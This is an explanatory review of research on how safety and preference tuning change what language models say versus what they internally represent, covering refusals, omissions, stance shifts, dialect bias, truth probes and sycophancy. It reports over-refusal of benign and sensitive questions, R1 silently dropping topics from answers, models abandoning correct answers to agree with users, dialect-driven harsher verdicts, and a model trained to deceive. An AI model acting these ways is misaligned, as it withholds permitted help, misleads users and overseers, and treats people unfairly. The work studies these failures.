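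Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, 2026) tested 26 models on 864 questions from surveys of values and political opinion in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 47 questions as benign, such as how important family is. They classed 29 as sensitive because safety tuning often targets their topics, which include homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. Tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones.

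In OLMo 3 32B, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9.3% after SFT to 18.6% after DPO, and to 35.7% after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The last figure comes from prompts that told the model to imagine being a citizen of a particular country, which tends to raise refusals. Still, the doubling during DPO is good evidence that preference tuning can remove claims from a model's answers. The later rise is harder to explain, because rewarding correct solutions would not obviously make a model refuse survey questions.

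The researchers also measured how well the remaining answers matched the surveys:

score = 1 − |ŷ − y| / (y_max − y_min)

Here ŷ is the model's answer, y is the country's average answer, and the denominator is the length of the answer scale. On a scale from 1 to 4, a model that answers 2.8 where the survey average is 3.4 scores 0.8. OLMo's score on sensitive questions was 0.599 after SFT, 0.670 after DPO and 0.667 at the final checkpoint. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that tuning filters the output and leaves the underlying information undamaged. The scores fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because they cover only the questions each checkpoint answered, and each checkpoint refused a different set.

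### What a refusing model might have answered

Even when a model refuses, it gives some probability to the valid answers at the first token of its response. To estimate what it would have answered, the researchers rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100%. For example, if "1" has a probability of 0.1%, "4" has 0.3% and the other options have zero, rescaling gives 25% and 75%, for an average answer of 3.25.

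On sensitive questions, these hidden answers scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for answers the models gave freely. The hidden answers were closer to the surveys in 19 of 23 tuned models. Zahraei and colleagues call this an "alignment veto", in which tuning blocks an accurate answer that the model has available.

The gap is small, less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, and may reflect which questions models refuse. They refused questions about homosexuality most often but were fairly accurate when they answered. They rarely refused questions about gender equality but answered them poorly. The hidden answers could therefore score higher because models refused easier questions. The average gap did not reappear on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions. The researchers also warn that the hidden answer to any single question can change when they reverse or relabel the options.

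Changing the prompt gives clearer evidence that the information survives tuning. When the researchers asked how an average person from a country would respond, tuned models refused fewer sensitive questions and their answers came closer to the survey averages. Base models, which rarely refused anyway, hardly improved. Suppressing an internal signal for refusal also led models to answer questions they had refused.

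"Most people in this country would say no" is a claim about a population rather than about the issue. A model that gives this answer still has information about public opinion, but the answer doesn't show whether the model would say no if it answered for itself.

Refusal also explains only part of the mismatch with the surveys. On 11 of the 29 sensitive questions, models refused often but were accurate when they answered. On nine others, mostly about gender equality, models answered freely but differed from the people surveyed, so removing refusals wouldn't help. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on sensitive questions and almost no extra refusals, which suggests that a developer can avoid both problems.

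### Declining to guess

"I don't know" can also hide information. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 201 models about 1,300 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of obscure academics. Each model's score was the share of questions it answered correctly, so "I don't know" counted the same as a wrong answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5%, Opus 4.7 scored 67.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%. Li notes that the later versions decline to answer far more often, and treats the scores of such models as lower bounds on their knowledge. But Li's comparison of the models' wrong answers suggests that versions 4.6 and 4.7 came from separate training runs, so their knowledge may also differ.

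A cleaner comparison comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 11 points lower with step-by-step reasoning on than off. Li attributes the drop largely to greater caution. Switching on reasoning doesn't delete facts from a model, so the missing answers were presumably still available. Requiring the model to guess would test this. If it then answered correctly, tuning or prompting had changed how readily it gave those answers. Otherwise, it had lost the facts or never had them.

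### Leaving things out without refusing

A model can also withhold information while appearing to answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) audited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes out its reasoning before its answer. They asked R1, in Mandarin, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China.

Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 (about 11%), the reasoning contained words that named the topic, but the answer contained none of them. These cases mostly involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II. Counting only refusals would have missed six out of seven failures.

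To find out what was missing from answers that stayed on topic, the researchers also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's actual answers often lacked words that V3 used, such as "objective", "data", "government" and "transparency". Qiu and colleagues see this as suppression of facts and of language about accountability. But the word most often missing means "review" or "comment", and "suggestion" and "improve" were also common on the list of missing words for specific events. V3 might well use such words if it treated the reasoning as a draft to critique, so some of the difference may not be due to censorship.

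The 72 off-topic answers are stronger evidence of omission, though they don't show that R1 had relevant facts to withhold. The words counted came from the prompt, and a model can repeat a topic's name in its reasoning without having information about it. Evidence that R1 left out facts would have to include specific claims that appear in its reasoning but not in its answer.

The audit can't show where the omissions come from, either. Some of the error messages came from DeepSeek's online service, which may filter text separately from the model. The audit illustrates how a model can omit information without refusing, but it doesn't measure the effect of preference tuning because it covers only one finished product and no earlier checkpoint.

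### Where a model's stances come from

Opinions are easier to trace through training, because a researcher can train a model and keep every checkpoint. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (*Value Drifts*, 2025) did this with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and sampled five answers to each question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer was for, against or neutral on the topic.

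SFT changed the models' stances quickly. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, raised the share of neutral responses on immigration by 38 percentage points, and that share was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, raised support for immigration by 15 points and barely changed the share of neutral responses.

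The training answers probably explain the difference. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so a model can pick up political stances from data that nobody chose for its political content.

The researchers then applied three preference-tuning methods: PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version. The table gives the change in support, in percentage points, after training on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.

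| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues understate some of these changes by calling them minimal. Two of the shifts on climate change are larger than the 15-point rise in support that the researchers treat as a real effect of Alpaca. The small figures for DPO also leave out a shift of about 10 points from neutral to opposed on immigration and climate change. A fairer conclusion would be that standard preference tuning usually changed stances less than SFT on WildChat did.

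The researchers suspected that the preference data did little to shift models' stances. In UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed more in length, tone or writing style. If the researchers are right, the "just style" view may be partly right about stances because of what the usual datasets contain, and different data could give a different result.

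### Preference data that take sides

To test this, the researchers had a language model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked every supporting answer as preferred in one version of the dataset and every opposing answer as preferred in another.

When the preference data favored supporting answers, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. When the data favored opposing answers, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, which didn't become its most common stance. PPO again changed almost nothing.

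The partial shift fits the tuning formula, in which rare answers become common only if they score highly. If 5% of a model's answers oppose immigration, tuning must multiply their weight by 19 relative to the other answers to bring them to half. The researchers attribute PPO's lack of movement to the KL penalty, and found that PPO moved the model further with a smaller β. It can't be a general limit on reinforcement learning, because PPO and DPO optimize the same objective.

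Preference tuning can therefore change which side a model takes when the judges consistently favor one side. It is less clear what SFT on WildChat did to the models that became neutral. Their open-ended answers stopped favoring a side, but the same happened with the model in the immigration example, and its underlying lean did not change.

### Balanced answers from Llama 3.1

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked for a partisan lean inside the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The study used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. The probe, trained on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, had found a direction in the tuned model's activations that separated Republican tweets from Democratic ones well. Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences and measured where their activations fell along that direction.

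The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, with higher numbers on the Republican side, while the tuned model's ranged only from −0.01 to 0.39. The content of the text also changed. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the tuned model described the proposal. The base model called abortion access "a right, not a privilege", while the tuned model called it a complex topic and began to list arguments.

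But the base model probably had no political view for tuning to hide. Its completions attacked Medicare for All, defended abortion access, and continued a sentence about the conservative Heritage Foundation in the foundation's own voice. Like the base model in Shanahan's example of the divisive politician, it seems to have continued each sentence as some likely author would. Tuning replaced these varied voices with one balanced voice.

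The partisan direction clearly exists after tuning, because researchers found it in the tuned model. The evidence that tuning compressed it is weaker. Tam acknowledges that a probe fitted to the tuned model may not measure partisanship in the base model, and didn't train a separate probe for the base model.

The probe also responds to style. The tuned model's average score was 0.169, on the Republican side, although its answers were balanced. About two thirds of that score is a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. The feature of the activations that contributed most to the score responds to numbered points, cited sources and formal language. Republicans wrote most of the tweets that activated this feature strongly, so the probe scores a neutral answer written as a numbered list as slightly Republican.

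Tam then added features linked to partisan rhetoric to both models' activations as they wrote. One such change made the base model call federal diversity programs "a joke", while the tuned model still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that tuning cut the connection between the partisan direction and the text. That seems too strong, because pushing the tuned model along the full partisan direction in earlier experiments did change its stance, sometimes towards the wrong party. The connection may only be weaker or harder to activate. The comparison also covers only one model, and it can't separate the effects of SFT and DPO because the model's post-training included both.

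A forced choice could show more directly whether the tuned model leans to one side. Studies that require tuned models to agree or disagree with political statements often find a lean to the left. Tam suggests that the format may produce this result, because the model can't give its usual balanced answer. But users impose the same format when they ask an assistant to pick one of two policies, so they will see whatever lean it produces. Testing consecutive checkpoints on the same choices, in many wordings, would show which training stage created or changed that lean.

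### Stated stereotypes and reactions to dialect

Research on racial stereotypes has gone further in comparing what a model writes about a group with how it treats people who seem to belong to it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. They gave language models tweets in African American English and in Standard American English and asked what the writer was like. The prompts never mentioned race, and in one set of tweets, each pair had the same meaning.

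For a set of n matched pairs, the association between the dialect and a trait t is

q(t) = (1/n) Σ log [p(t | xᵢ) / p(t | yᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is a tweet in African American English, yᵢ is its Standard American English counterpart, and p is the probability the model assigns to the trait when the prompt contains the tweet. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after xᵢ and 0.1% after yᵢ, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference on average.

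To study the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. They took the five adjectives each model linked most strongly with African Americans or with the dialect, and averaged people's ratings of them on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Uses African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

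When prompts named the group, GPT-3's top adjectives included "aggressive" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's included "brilliant" and "imaginative". But GPT-3.5's top adjectives still included "lazy", "dirty" and "rude" when prompts showed only the dialect.

These judgments can affect decisions. The models tested convicted hypothetical defendants in 68.7% of cases when the defendant's statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

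Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to mask racism on the surface, so the positive adjectives alone are poor evidence that a stereotype has gone. Equal verdicts and job suggestions for people who differ only in dialect would be better evidence. GPT-3.5 had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Finding no significant change in the dialect scores also doesn't prove that they stayed the same.

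### What later experiments found

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tuned Llama 3 8B themselves with DPO, ORPO and RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning, mostly on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. None of the methods changed the overall pattern of dialect associations much. Associations with named racial groups changed more in most tests, but the researchers used few terms for those groups and the measurements were noisy.

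The pattern was more complicated than in the earlier study. Llama 3 linked both very favorable and very unfavorable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English. SFT before DPO made the associations harder to change. DPO changed the average dialect score for traits by 0.175 without SFT and by 0.053 after it.

This is better evidence about preference tuning than the GPT-3 comparison, but it doesn't show that dialect bias is permanent. Barnhart and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and their preference data weren't designed to correct reactions to dialect. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more post-training, showed a flatter pattern, although it now linked most traits with Standard American English.

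*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that tuning made Llama 3 70B less likely to agree with biased statements about "black" but more likely to pair the word with negative ones. When asked whether it agreed with statements linking "black" with guilt, weapons or negative words, the base model gave biased responses 49.6% of the time, and the tuned model 8.1%. When asked to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", the base model paired "black" with the negative word in 64.1% of responses, and the tuned model in 91.4%. An unbiased model would score about 50% on the pairing test.

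The tuned model may have treated the words as colors rather than as descriptions of people. The figure was almost the same, 93.6%, when the prompt made clear that the words were colors, but it fell to 38.5% when the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead. Sun and colleagues argue that tuning makes the model less likely to represent race when the wording is ambiguous, so its safeguards don't activate. Their results support that explanation, but they also mean that the rise to 91.4% isn't straightforward evidence of stronger racial prejudice, because part of what changed was how the model interpreted the question.

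How users signal their identity can also affect refusals. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two tuned models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, over 2,000 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. Stating that the user was a Black man increased refusals. Writing the instruction in African American English instead reduced refusals to nearly zero, and the answers contained more negative material, especially about politics and religion.

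The dialect prompts were artificial, and without base models the study can't show that tuning caused the difference. But it does show why a refusal is weak evidence of a changed view, since the same model may refuse a request from someone who mentions being Black and answer it for someone who only writes in a dialect associated with Black speakers.

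## What changes inside the model

A model that refuses a question under one prompt but answers it under another must still be able to answer it, so varying the prompt indirectly shows what tuning has left in place. With open models, researchers can also read and alter the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Much of what base models represent about simple facts survives post-training, but their answers can still reverse.

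### Reading and altering activations

A language model processes a prompt in a stack of layers, usually several dozen. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The first word of the answer depends on the last layer's activations at the prompt's last token.

To build a linear probe, researchers collect a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for many statements known to be true or false. They then fit a classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers. If it can sort new statements correctly, the activations contain information about truth in a simple form. The weights define a "truth direction". In steering, researchers shift the activations along such a direction to see whether the model's answer changes.

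In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model correctly labels "The city of Paris is in France" true and "The city of Seattle is in France" false. If copying the activations at the city's name from the first run into the second changes the label to true, those activations carried the information that determined the label. Researchers can also patch between two checkpoints given the same prompt to find where they differ.

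Model stitching joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. This works because both checkpoints started from the same weights. If replacing a tuned model's first eight layers with those of its base model makes it answer like the base model, then the effect of tuning depended on changes in those layers.

### Representation and answer

A model's activations may contain information that its answer doesn't use. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) therefore distinguishes what a model represents from how it turns that into an answer.

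In a made-up example, a model's activations contain two numbers for each statement about a city. The first, t, is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second, a, is 1 if the city is in the country mentioned and −1 if it isn't, whether or not the statement contains "not". The model answers "True" when the score

s = w₁t + w₂a

is above zero. Before tuning, w₁ is 0.2 and w₂ is 1. Tuning swaps the two weights.

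| Statement | t | a | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

The activations are the same before and after tuning, so a truth probe would work perfectly on both versions of the model. But tuning has corrected both answers about the negated statements. It has therefore changed what the model asserts, and not only the phrasing, even though the representation is intact.

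### Facts, truth and refusal in Llama 3.1

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with two models tuned from it, Meta's finished assistant and the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint. They used patching to map which layers and tokens mattered when each model judged simple statements. Across seven sets of statements, the base model's maps correlated with the tuned models' maps at 0.979 to 0.998.

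The scoring may have inflated these figures a little, because it set all effects in the lower half of the range to zero. Matching locations also don't show that the content is the same, since training could replace one fact with another in the same place. The researchers therefore also patched between models, and found that copying activations from the base model into a tuned one nearly always worked, but the reverse often failed. The tuned models could still use the base model's representations, but they had also developed new ones that the base model couldn't use.

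The truth direction changed little. A probe fitted to the base model sorted the tuned models' activations about as accurately as their own probes did, differing by less than four percentage points. Steering with the base model's truth direction also flipped the tuned models' verdicts about as well as steering with their own.

For refusal, by contrast, adding the assistant's own direction to its activations made it refuse all 100 harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8% of them. Adding the base model's direction to the SFT checkpoint produced refusals 85% of the time, so the change was smaller in that model.

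Du and colleagues also examined whether "entropy neurons" cause tuned models' overconfidence. These neurons in the last layer spread out or concentrate the next-token probabilities without changing their order, much as temperature does. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so the researchers concluded that these neurons can't explain the change in confidence. But they compared only the neurons' weights. Tuning could still change how active the neurons are, so the neurons remain a possible cause.

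None of this isolates the effect of preference tuning, because Meta didn't train its assistant from the Tülu checkpoint. An experiment by Lee and colleagues (2024), summarized by Du and colleagues, comes closer. They found that DPO made a model less toxic without removing the components that promote toxic text. Instead, the model learned adjustments across the network that bypass those components.

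The truth direction is also less stable outside plain statements of fact. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, collected cases in which a model either dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise or kept it. They tested whether probes trained on other kinds of truth, such as facts and logic, could tell the two apart. In the base versions of two Llama models, the probes ranked a random pair of cases correctly 74% of the time. In the chat versions, they did so 62% and 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Post-training had moved the representation of this kind of falsehood away from the others, so a probe that works on statements about cities may not detect when a model is only agreeing with its user.

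### Judging who wrote a text

Laubrock asked six base models and their tuned versions whether short German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries came from a human or an AI. The test is useful because the right answer is known and the prompt contains everything needed to reach it.

The measure of success is

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that a model leans more towards "AI" for a random AI text than for a random human one, and z converts this probability to standard deviations of a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 is chance, a d′ of 1 means that the model orders 76% of pairs correctly, and a negative d′ means that it orders most pairs incorrectly.

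Probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The models' own answers were often near chance, and post-training made them worse. When the models were given the same plain prompt before and after post-training, the d′ of their answers fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 0.34 across all 18 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so it ordered only about 24% of pairs correctly.

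Users might not have noticed much of this decline. The scores come from the probabilities of the two answer words, and in 23 of 36 conditions a model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. The result is therefore better evidence of how tuning changes a model's use of information than of how it changes the claims people read.

Laubrock traced the change most closely in OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, which have checkpoints for each stage. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2's d′ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at SFT and was −0.46 after DPO. Apertus's d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at SFT and then stayed near zero. Preference tuning changed d′ little in either model. It had a larger effect in one version of OLMo 3, whose d′ on the chats fell from −0.09 after SFT to −0.30 after DPO.

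The decline in d′ came mainly from the lower layers, which is evidence that tuning does more than adjust the last steps before the output. An Apertus hybrid with the base model's first 8 layers and the SFT model's other 24 had a d′ of 0.59, slightly better than the base model. The opposite hybrid, with only its first 8 layers from the SFT model, fell to −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers were enough to produce nearly the whole decline. Both Apertus hybrids fell outside the range of the two models they came from, so stitching can create effects of its own, and the exact numbers may be somewhat unreliable.

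In the patching experiments, swapping the activations for the text itself between the base and SFT checkpoints made almost no difference halfway up the network. Swapping those for the question and answer cue that followed the text transferred most or all of the change. By that depth, the two checkpoints differed mainly in how they used the text to answer the question. In Apertus's lower layers, part of the difference was in the activations for the text itself, so SFT hadn't left the representation of the text completely intact.

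### When tuning repairs an answer

Tuning had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The highest possible d′ here is 4.54.

| d′ | OLMo 2 7B | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 3 7B Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, base model | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Probe, final model | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Answers, base model | 0.80 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Answers, after SFT | 3.36 | 4.54 | 3.77 |
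| Answers, final model | 3.10 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The Apertus base model is close to the made-up example. A probe could read the truth of every statement from its activations, yet the model leaned towards "True" more often for the false statements. SFT changed the model's judgments from mostly backwards to correct, while the probe's score stayed at 4.54. The unchanged score therefore doesn't show that tuning changed only phrasing, and the one-word answers left hardly any phrasing to change.

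The repair also involved more than the last step. In both the OLMo 2 and the Apertus base models, a probe trained on simple statements classified negated ones backwards, as if the word "not" were missing. After SFT, it classified them the right way round. In OLMo 2, copying only the SFT model's activations for the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair. SFT had changed how this model represented the statement, and the base model's upper layers could use the new representation. Du and colleagues are right that much of the truth representation carries over, but negated statements are an important exception.

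A model's internal representations and its output can also improve together. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo 2 7B recalled information from its prompt. After SFT, failures fell from 194 to 58 out of 400, and probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953. After DPO, 49 failures remained, so preference tuning again changed little.

Training data may explain why tuning improved one judgment and harmed another. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false in OLMo 2's SFT data, and none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. To test this, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 extra judgments of who had written a news article. Correct labels raised d′ on the newspaper segments to 2.18, compared with −0.06 for random labels. But they lowered d′ on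 the chats to −0.58, because the features that mark AI-written news don't mark AI-written chat messages in the same way. The results of probes on the texts' own activations changed little.

Random labels also reorganized the activations at the answer position but barely changed the answers to the newspaper segments. The size of an internal change therefore does not prove whether a model's claims have changed.

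### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads responsible when a model can answer a question correctly but doesn't because the user believes something else.

Researchers ran each question with and without a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)", and patched activations from one run into the other. In the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion began to affect the last token around layer 12, and the model began retrieving its answer at layer 17. Different attention heads carried the opinion and retrieved the answer. On questions where the model always gave in to the user, patching the four strongest "opinion heads" with their output from the run without an opinion reduced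 how often it gave in to 13.5%.

The researchers then compared the tuned model with its base version. In each model, they patched one head at a time and measured what share of the shift towards the wrong answer this undid. The average was about 12% for the ten strongest answer-retrieval heads in both models. For the ten strongest opinion heads, it was 11.6% in the tuned model but only 5.1% in the base model.

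Choosing heads because they are strong in the tuned model somewhat exaggerates their growth. But a line fitted to the tuned model's effects against the base model's for all the early heads still had a slope of 1.33, compared with 1.01 for the late heads. Only the tuned model's prompts had a chat template, which could account for part of the difference.

Post-training seems to have left the model's mechanism for finding the right answer almost unchanged while giving the user's opinion more weight. When the user is wrong, this can change the model's answer from right to wrong. Measuring only the retrieval heads would have suggested that nothing had changed.

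Other research complicates the idea that tuning causes this kind of sycophancy. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* found that four of five base models almost never gave in to a misleading cue, and attributed this susceptibility largely to tuning. Three of the same researchers, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), later reported in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that such comparisons are flawed because most base models can barely answer questions in a chat format, which leaves few correct answers for a cue to overturn. In plain text, base models often gave in to the cue. Tuning then made this significantly less frequent in four of six models, but raised the rate in OLMo 2 from 33% to 43%.

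The later paper is more convincing because it tested both formats and intervened on the heads. Copying the base model's weights for the relevant heads into a tuned model barely changed how often it gave in, so tuning hadn't built the behavior into those heads. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, with no misleading cues, was enough to produce the behavior in chat format. The large rise after SFT in the earlier paper may therefore be due in large part to the prompt format.

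Gupta and colleagues also compared DPO checkpoints with the models that developers trained from them by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Cues had a stronger effect after reinforcement learning in 12 of 13 tests. In Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the two checkpoints moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. They didn't measure what DPO itself had added.

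### Whom a fact-checking model believes

AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, asked models whether social media posts were true and varied the job in the poster's profile, so the same claim might come from a line cook or an accountant. The claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so the right verdicts were known.

When the poster had a lower-status job, the base version of OLMo 2 32B was slightly less likely to call a claim false, and the final version was slightly more likely. The total change was under one percentage point, but it appeared again in a test on new claims, for which the researchers had fixed their predictions in advance.

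Probes identified the type of job with about 100% accuracy at every stage, so tuning hadn't improved the model's ability to distinguish job types. The researchers then steered the model along the direction that separated lower-status from higher-status jobs. In the base model's deep layers, steering towards lower status moved the verdict towards "true". After SFT, it moved the verdict towards "false", and this effect roughly doubled over the later stages, including DPO. The gap in the verdicts' probabilities reached about its full size at SFT.

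The model does use this information differently, but the practical effect is tiny, since only about 2% of pairs received different verdicts because of the job. If we count verdicts instead of probabilities, training mostly removed the base model's leniency and left the two groups about equal.

The effect also depends on the training recipe. It appeared in the two models trained with the Tülu 3 recipe, OLMo 2 32B and Tülu 3 70B, but not in Meta's assistant built on the same Llama base model as Tülu 3. None of seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, showed more doubt toward lower-status posters. In Tülu 3 70B, the change was 0.012 after SFT, 0.016 after DPO and 0.021 at the end of training, on a scale where 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points. Any contribution from DPO in this model was very small.

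### Why a probe doesn't measure belief

When a model answers wrongly but a truth probe on its activations is accurate, it may be fair in some cases to describe the model as knowing the truth and saying something else. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which SFT damaged a model's ability to say "I don't know", although a probe fitted to the base model could still distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions using the tuned model's activations. The tuned model still had some internal signal that it lacked an answer, but no longer reported this to the user.

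But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In the fact-checking experiment, probes identified a poster's star sign as accurately as the poster's job, yet steering along the star-sign direction had no more effect than steering in a random direction. For authorship, a classifier that counted only words and word pairs had a d′ of 1.73 on the chats, higher than the typical probe's. The authorship probes may therefore have detected little more than word choices visible in the text.

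A truth probe may also respond to qualities other than truth, such as how coherent or likely a statement is (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, 2026) or whether it is commonly believed (*Truth-value judgment in language models*, 2024). A probe trained on statements about capitals and chemical elements can't separate these possibilities, because true statements on those subjects are usually also familiar and widely accepted. Misconceptions would be a better test, because they are false but can be more familiar than the truth. The partisan direction found in Llama 3.1's activations has a similar weakness, since it also responded to numbered lists.

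The result can depend on which token the probe reads. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with rewards to deceive in some contexts. A truth probe ranked the statements exactly backwards at the last token before the answer, but it still worked two tokens earlier. Models that had only been told to deceive showed the same reversal when they deceived every time. The probe may have been reading what the model was about to say when it was applied near the answer.
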